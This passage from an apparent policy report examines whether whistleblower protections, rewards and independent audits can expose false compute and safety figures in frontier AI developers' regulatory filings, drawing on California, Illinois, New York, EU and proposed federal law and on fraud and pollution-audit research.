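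Even when the burden of proof favours the employee, the reason for a dismissal can be disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies, and was unrelated to the objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may judge for themselves how risky it is to object.

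### The older law that covers the engineer

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which long predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a superior with reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a state or federal law. SB 53 is a state law, and the new chapter expressly preserves the right of employees it doesn't cover to report violations of SB 53. The engineer can therefore tell the attorney general about the missing transparency report.

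The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53. Employees can recover lost pay and damages, plus a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the person who receives it already knows about the problem. The ruling would help an engineer who complains to the manager who chose the false number.

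Section 1102.5 also covers federal crimes, so it protects an engineer who reports that their company gave the Commerce Department a false answer. But it protects an employee who warns of a danger only if they reasonably believe someone has broken the law. It doesn't generally cover independent contractors, and an employee who goes straight to a newspaper has a weak claim to protection.

### Is California's protection an illusion?

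*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. Luskin welcomes the internal channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights, but thinks the many qualifications make the law "all but unusable" for whistleblowers and will lead to long, expensive litigation.

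SB 53's defenders have a good reply about false reports. An employee who isn't covered by the new chapter can use section 1102.5, and one who is covered can use both, since the remedies are cumulative. Luskin accepts that Californians can also sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy, and considers that older claim easier to use than SB 53. The critics are more convincing about lawful dangers. If a developer has reported everything accurately and a researcher fears an accident that might kill ten people, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 offers the researcher much protection. The critics are also right that contractors, who do some of the testing, have no clear protection under either law.

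California law protects an employee who knows about a false report, but most of that protection predates SB 53. The new law mainly adds duties for companies, and employees can report violations of those duties.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's chapter, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the anonymous channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients. It omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and legal fees, and states that it creates no private right to sue over violations.

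An amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act makes up for most of this. From January 2027, employers may not retaliate against any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the Illinois Act. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, although the neighbouring paragraphs do, so an employee could argue that it protects even a disclosure to the press. A court might not agree. The Whistleblower Act also covers reports to government agencies of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

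New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, fills part of the gap. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally try to alert the employer before going to the government, except in cases such as imminent danger.

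In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's portal, anonymously if they prefer. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the invitation covers violations of both federal and state law. An engineer in San Francisco could use the portal, but New York's ban on retaliation might not apply, because a state's employment laws mainly protect people who work there.

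### Reporting to Brussels

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees, volunteers and shareholders. It protects them only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. They can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

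A false compute figure fits the directive well, because giving the Commission an incorrect answer breaches the AI Act whether or not it hides a danger. If the employer then punishes the person who reported it, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Employees can't sign these rights away.

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model developer can send documents anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions through an encrypted mailbox. An engineer in Dublin can report through the channel and rely on the directive for protection.

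An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but probably has no legal protection for doing so. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, which generally don't govern a dismissal in California. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports about state and federal law, so they are unlikely to cover a report that the company gave the Commission a false answer. The largest American developers employ most of their technical staff in the US, so the directive offers the least protection to the people most likely to know about a false compute total.

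### The federal bills

No general federal law protects private employees who report dangers from AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would create one. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
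- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology.

Employees could report to a regulator, the police, Congress or a superior. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies are better than SB 53's: the old job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. Employers couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

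The bill might not protect the safety researcher, because it covers only violations of federal law and a false biology result in a transparency report violates California law. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to add state AI laws. The researcher could claim that the false result hid a danger, but would then have to show that the company failed to respond "appropriately", a term the bill doesn't define. Gitau and colleagues fear that an employer could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial, and want to delete this condition. They also want to protect the staff of outside evaluation organisations, who don't work for the developer but may see it report test results selectively.

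Twenty-two groups wrote in favour of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows it was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

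Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included a narrower whistleblower clause in their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act. It protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but not those who reported dangers that broke no law. In most cases, the clause would still have protected someone who exposed a developer's false report, because the draft would also have made developers' reporting duties a matter of federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the draft as raising state whistleblower protections to a national standard.

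The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, omits the clause, although Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On its face, the bill would not displace California's ban on retaliation. But part of that ban protects reports of SB 53 violations, and few violations would remain to report if the state could no longer enforce SB 53's reporting duties. Employees in California would then have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations of any federal law, including the FRONTIER Act.

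| Law or proposal | Who can use it | Is a false figure enough without any danger? | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Labor Code section 1107.1 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Yes, if it violates SB 53 | In force |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Yes, if it violates state or federal law | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended | All employees | Yes, if it violates the Illinois Act | Amendment in force from January 2027 |
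| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees and many contractors | Yes, if it violates a law | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Only if it violates federal law | Bill in Congress |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed developers and their contractors if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. Anthropic has been subject to these rules since its listing. They would protect a researcher who reports that the company misled investors about an important safety test, but probably not an engineer who reports a 9% error in the compute figure for one model.

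### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known attempt to keep AI employees quiet put their shares at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to disparage it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* values those shares at about $1.7 million, and Sayidali and colleagues value them at nearly $2 million.

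The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, because ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. LawAI, a legal research group, says the controversy helped persuade lawmakers to propose the federal bill.

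Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and made them give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

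An SEC rule already bars companies from using contracts to obstruct such reports, even if they never enforce the contracts, and one company paid $18 million for breaking it. Sayidali and colleagues want the federal AI bill to include a similar ban because employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable will obey it anyway, an effect found in a Government Accountability Office report they cite. SB 53 does forbid developers from entering into contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it sets no specific fine for doing so.

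### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and acknowledges their right to take concerns to the government. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that no other leading developer had published its full whistleblowing policy.

Anthropic, too, had included non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and told former employees that they were free to raise safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to give staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

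These promises can go further than the law, since SB 53 doesn't protect statements to the public. But a company can change its policy, and an employee who relied on the old version might have to persuade a court that it was part of the employment contract.

### Shares, visas and trade secrets

Technical staff usually receive part of their pay as shares that vest over several years, and they normally lose the unvested ones when they leave. A company can therefore put pressure on employees without threatening shares they already own. An engineer at Anthropic with 10,000 unvested shares would lose about $1.2 million at the early December price of roughly $120. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts haven't settled whether a wrongly dismissed employee can recover unvested shares, and they want the federal bill to mention these shares expressly.

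At a private company such as OpenAI, employees can often sell their vested shares only in sales that the company organises, so the company can decide who takes part. A stock market listing removes much of that power once any initial restrictions on selling end. It also gives employees a new reason to stay silent, because their shares may lose value when their disclosure becomes news.

Foreign employees who are fired may also have to leave the country before a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful, which can take years. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers in the US, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Gitau and colleagues propose banning employers from using immigration status to retaliate.

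Finally, the evidence is usually secret. A log showing 25,000 chips running for 30 days reveals how the company trains its models. If an employee takes it, the company could sue for theft of a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a US federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the European Commission. Copying one relevant log for the attorney general is therefore fairly safe, but an employee who downloads the whole cluster's records to sort through at home risks a lawsuit.

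### Who pays a reward

None of the AI laws or bills in the table pays whistleblowers a reward. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that Grassley's bill doesn't offer one, unlike some other federal programmes. The SEC pays tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act generally gives insiders 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from companies that cheated it.

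The safety researcher could earn an SEC reward if the false biology result also misled investors, but the engineer's report about the compute figure almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Copying the SEC's reward rules into SB 53 would change little, because the SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53's largest penalty for one violation is exactly $1 million. Even if that penalty qualified, the maximum reward of 30% would be $300,000, a quarter of what the engineer with 10,000 unvested shares stands to lose.

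## How often do insiders expose false reports?

The engineer with 10,000 unvested shares has a strong financial reason to keep quiet about the ten missing days of reinforcement learning. Some people speak up anyway, but there seem to be no statistics on how many AI employees do. The best evidence comes from accounting and health care, where researchers have studied whistleblowers for about two decades.

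### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and excluded smaller and foreign companies, cases that were dismissed, and settlements under $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

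Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, probably exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share of all 216 cases is about 12%.

These figures depend on a strict definition, because the researchers credited whoever started the exposure. They attribute Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the exposure would also be credited to the media, so the true share for employees is probably higher.

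Money made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can often earn a reward for reporting fraud, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in all other industries. Health care may differ in other ways too, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for several industry characteristics.

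Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Their data end in 2004, which is early to judge, but employees already had little reason to trust the law. In the law's first three years, the Labor Department sided with employees in only 13 of the 361 complaints it resolved. The study could name only 17 employees, and 82% of them said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

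### Frauds that nobody catches

A count of exposed frauds leaves out the ones that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many there are.

About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal they all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to go through the old accounts carefully. Reporters and short sellers were also searching among these companies for the next Enron. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so no company could have behaved better because it expected the extra attention. The calculation is then a simple ratio:

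share of frauds caught in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Suppose that investigators and others exposed fraud at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients. If the two groups cheated equally often, two out of three frauds at the ordinary companies stayed hidden. The actual ratio of the first rate to the second ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the type of misconduct. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). They conclude that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

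The method fails if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, but earlier research cited in the paper found that they had no more accounting corrections than similar companies with other auditors. The estimate that a third of frauds are caught in normal times is at least as likely to be too high as too low, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some.

That third includes frauds exposed by anyone, including auditors and journalists. If employees start about 12% of exposures, and the public learns of between 33% and 47% of frauds (the higher figure is for securities fraud in general), employees expose roughly 4% to 6% of all frauds. This crude estimate combines two samples. But in the earlier example of a lie worth $50 million, lying became unprofitable only if the developer faced at least an 8% chance of paying the full European fine. Insiders alone would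 not expose lies often enough to make this lie unprofitable, even if every exposure led to the maximum fine.

### Do companies behave better when insiders might talk?

Even if whistleblowers expose few frauds, managers' fear of them could keep many companies honest. Three studies have tested this idea or a similar one.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that after a whistleblower's allegation, companies misreported their finances less than comparable companies did, and that the improvement lasted at least two years. The sample was 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the government of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. The sample leaves out whistleblowers who never filed such a complaint, as POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial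 Misconduct* notes. The study shows how companies behave after an accusation, when they expect regulators to be watching. A developer that has never been accused may not feel that pressure.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, come closer to measuring companies' fear of whistleblowers. In 2011 the SEC set up a whistleblower reward programme under the Dodd-Frank Act. It covered all listed companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group, so the researchers used state law to find one. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Companies those funds invested in already had to worry about paid whistleblowers, so the new federal rewards should have affected them less.

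Compared with those companies, the estimated probability of accounting fraud at the others fell by 12% to 22%. If 10% of companies were committing fraud, a 17% fall, the middle of that range, would reduce the share to just over 8%. That is a worthwhile improvement for a programme that pays its rewards out of penalties, but most of the fraud would remain.

The probability is also a statistical estimate, because Berger and Lee used the F-score, a formula that uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely the company is to have manipulated them. Researchers built the formula from decades of known accounting cases. Nobody has a comparable score for training compute or safety tests, so it would be hard to measure whether a new whistleblower law had made AI reports more honest.

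Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested whether bigger rewards bring more people forward, using more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act and three appeals court decisions that made such suits more lucrative in only some parts of the US. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit there, and slightly more suits ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra accusations were not mostly frivolous. Employees were also as likely as before to complain inside the company first.

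The same study found less severe consequences for whistleblowers than the 17 earlier cases had suggested. Their income was up to 8.6% (about $6,500 a year) lower than that of similar colleagues, and the expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than 21 years of that loss. The income figures are rough because the researchers estimated them from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood. More than a third of the whistleblowers said the company had fired them, and they reported an internal investigation by the company in only 6% of cases.

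The study covers only people who sued over fraud against the government. It therefore leaves out those who knew something and said nothing, who matter most for estimating how many AI employees would come forward.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) linked whistleblowers' involvement to higher penalties, longer prison sentences for executives and a faster start to enforcement. This may be because insiders supply better evidence, or because they are more likely to report the worst cases.

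### When could an AI employee earn a reward?

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for obtaining public money by fraud. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the suit succeeds, the company owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the person who sued typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

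Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The government hasn't collected all of that money, because the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that is still on appeal, according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. More than $5.7 billion of the total came from health care.

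An AI developer could face such a suit if it lied to win or keep government business. Suppose the Defense Department pays $10 million for a model on condition that it has passed a security test, and the developer falsely claims that it did. If a model that hasn't passed is worthless to the department, the company owes $30 million plus penalties, and the employee who exposed the lie could receive $4.5 million to $9 million. Under the Supreme Court's *Escobar* ruling (2016), the employee would have to show that the lie mattered to the decision to pay.

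A company that publishes a false transparency report under SB 53 isn't asking the government for money, so the act normally wouldn't apply. An employee might argue that the company has cheated the state of the penalty it would have owed. The federal act covers people who avoid paying a debt to the government, and in *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016) an employee sued because DuPont hadn't reported gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. A federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument, holding that a fine nobody has yet imposed is not a debt. A claim over the missing ten days of reinforcement learning would probably fail for the same reason.

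The SEC's rewards depend on harm to investors rather than loss of public money, so the researcher with the false biology result might earn one, but the engineer almost certainly wouldn't. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each. The total was $600 million in 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

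Few tips to the SEC lead to a reward. In the 2025 financial year the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 48 people (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026)). Excluding the tips from those two people, that is about one award for every 300 tips. This ratio is rough because awards usually come years after the tip. The SEC also turns down people who come forward only after it has asked them about the matter, and it reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long.

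### What AI insiders have disclosed since 2024

AI employees have talked to the press and the authorities quite often since 2024, mostly about decisions, contracts and priorities. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Former employees exposed OpenAI's exit agreements the same month. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week; the company denied cutting corners. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 accused it of gambling with people's lives, a judgement that can't be confirmed from logs.

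No public disclosure by an AI insider appears to have corrected a false figure in an official report, though three came fairly close.

In 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing several people who knew the team's work, that the company had never provided close to that amount and had turned down the team's requests for much less. This is the closest case to an insider correcting a compute figure, but the 20% was a promise, not a report of actual use, and the insiders didn't give the real percentage.

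Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit terms, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the tests had used the model, but after the article appeared, it confirmed that they had and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. If a company made such a denial today in a report under SB 53, an insider like Kokotajlo could expose it without any data, because they would only need to know whether a meeting took place.

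The third case did involve a published test result. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Outside researchers noticed that Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, instead of the one it released. LMArena then ranked the released version, which came 32nd. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By then outsiders had known about the LMArena entry for nine months. They could catch it because anyone could use the released model, but they couldn't check a private test for dangerous capabilities this way.

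Insiders have also revealed an incident that a company hadn't made public. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024, citing two people, that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. OpenAI had told its whole staff and its board, yet the incident took more than a year to come out. No frontier AI law existed at the time, so this wasn't a false report.

No known case yet supports the idea that insiders will catch false figures in frontier AI reports. The laws that require these reports are new, so there has been little time for a case to appear. The public record is also incomplete. An employee may have corrected a figure through a company's internal channel, or told California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office in confidence. The attorney general's first yearly summary of such disclosures is due in 2027 and could reveal some cases.

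### Who would notice the missing ten days?

To expose the false compute total, someone has to know how long the training really took, see what the company reported, and understand that the law counts reinforcement learning. At the imaginary company few people can do all of this:

| Person | Knows the true number of days? | Sees the reported total? | Knows what the law counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the training cluster | Yes, for the jobs they ran | Only if the company publishes it | Probably not |
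| Accountant who pays for the chips | Knows the cost, but not which model used them | Probably not | Probably not |
| Lawyer who drafts the filing | Only what the managers say | Yes | Yes |
| Manager who chose the number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The manager who lied is the only person certain to have all the facts. The engineer could piece together what the others know by asking around, but might have no reason to. SB 53 makes the lie harder to detect, because an engineer can't notice an error in a total that the company never has to publish, or in a confidential summary that only a few lawyers and state officials have read.

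The number of people who know matters a great deal. If n people each have a probability q of speaking up, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows that a report is false has a 5% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), and they all decide independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 14% with three people and 92% with 50. Real colleagues don't decide independently, since each may wait for someone else to act or take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so 92% is too high. Even so, a false claim that a whole safety team can recognise, such as a pass on a test that everyone saw the model fail, is much riskier for a company than a false number that only three people understand.

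Employees who know a report is false have another reason to stay silent if they own shares in the company. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, a study of employees' allegations of financial misconduct, found that share prices fell by 2.8% on average in the days around the news, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. Those falls would cost the engineer with $1.2 million of shares about $34,000 and $88,000. News of a false compute total would probably lower the price much less. The engineer's far bigger risk is losing the job and, with it, all the unvested shares.

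There are good reasons to expect AI employees to expose false reports more often than the average accountant does. Many of them joined because they worry about what the technology could do. Kokotajlo was willing to give up his shares, and others signed the "right to warn" letter. Their skills are also in demand. Even in the sample of Dey and colleagues, which included many ordinary workers, the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. These figures come from the online profiles of only 89 people. Employees who have already sold enough shares to be rich can afford to lose the rest.

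The profession is also small. Researchers move between the leading companies, and some go on to evaluation groups or government institutes. Former colleagues who remember the cluster's size and how long it ran could recognize a false figure for total training compute. One of them might speak up years later from a safer job, perhaps while a European fine is still possible.

But strong convictions can also keep people quiet. An employee who thinks their company is the most careful one may fear that a scandal would help a more reckless competitor. Those who lose that faith often resign, after which they can no longer open the logs. That may be one reason departing researchers have told the public much more about their employers' culture than about their employers' numbers.

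Staff cannot expose an honest mistake that none of them has noticed, however principled they are. At the company with the faulty dashboard, nobody knows the true utilisation, so n in the formula is zero and the chance of exposure is also zero, whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers. If two engineers suspect the dashboard is wrong, they can report their suspicion, but someone still has to work out the real figure from the raw logs.

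## What do audits find that penalties and insiders miss?

By redoing a company's calculations, an auditor can find errors that nobody inside the company knows about. Frontier AI developers have had few such checks, so the best evidence on what outside checks find comes from those on tax returns and factory emissions.

### When there is a second source

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes an experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority. They drew a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Inspectors thoroughly audited the returns of half of them, without warning, and did not audit the rest.

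The Danish tax authority already has a second figure for most income, because employers report wages and banks report interest. Inspectors found that people had hidden about 0.3% of this income, but roughly 40% of the net income that only the taxpayer reports. The same law and penalties applied to both kinds of income, so the difference probably came from the second figure. The true gap may be wider, since inspectors can't count cash that left no trace.

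The following year, the authority wrote to some wage earners that it would certainly audit them, and to others that it would audit half of the people who got the letter. Both letters raised self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit raised it more. The letters had little effect on income reported by employers and banks, where there was little left to correct.

Training compute is like income that only the taxpayer reports, because no chip supplier or cloud company sends the authorities a second figure to compare with the developer's.

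A reported figure can also be badly wrong when everyone has followed the rules. John Liggio and colleagues (2019), in *Measured Canadian Oil Sands CO2 Emissions Are Higher than Estimates Made Using Internationally Recommended Methods*, flew an aircraft around oil sands facilities and measured the carbon dioxide in the surrounding air. From this they calculated that surface mining emitted 64% more greenhouse gas a year than the industry had reported, even though the companies had used up-to-date, recommended methods of estimation. The 64% is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from a limited number of flights to a whole year. But if it is even roughly right, the error was in the method, so neither a fine for lying nor a whistleblower hotline would have corrected the official number.

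### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many of these reports were false. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did.

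Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably never took all the samples.

The plants chose their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work, even though the formal rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant over the limit risked a fine or closure.

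The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

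Under the old rules, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It already had those penalties before, but they seem to have worked much better once it could expect to learn which plants were that far over.

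The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say which mattered most. A chimney reading is also much easier to repeat than a safety test on an AI model. The conflict of interest does carry over, and American investors had already seen it at Enron. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company's accounts while earning about $52 million from it in 2000, roughly half for consulting and other non-audit work.

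After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't require it.

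Company-paid auditors have a mixed record. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors mainly choose risky audits. Auditors do catch some fraud, as the study of 216 corporate frauds showed.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer covered by the Illinois Act must hire an independent auditor once a year.

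The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section sets rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who follows the wording therefore has to check whether the company's public claims were true, as well as whether it published the required documents.

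Incident reports come under Section 15, which the audit clause doesn't mention. Lawyers disagree about whether audits cover them anyway. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes one limited to the section on frameworks, which fits the text better. But another clause lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, if it requires audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois. Legislators seem to have believed their own audit covered incident reporting.

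Section 10 doesn't mention training compute either, but the auditor needs to know which models crossed the compute threshold to tell whether a transparency report is missing. The bigger gap is that a company can hide the fact that any of its models crossed the threshold. It then won't appear to be a frontier developer, so it can avoid the audit that would have exposed it.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within those limits, the developer picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can pick a different auditor the next year. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee takes a job at the developer, and its penalties don't apply to auditors. If someone on the audit team has a conflict of interest, such as shares from an old job at the developer,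 the report has to disclose it, but the act doesn't expressly exclude that person from the audit.

Gujarat's old system had a maximum term and a threat of decertification, and it still failed. The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois, because Gujarat's regulator barely read the reports, while the AI auditor's signed report goes on a public website. Rivals and former employees can look for errors in it there, but only in the parts the developer leaves in.

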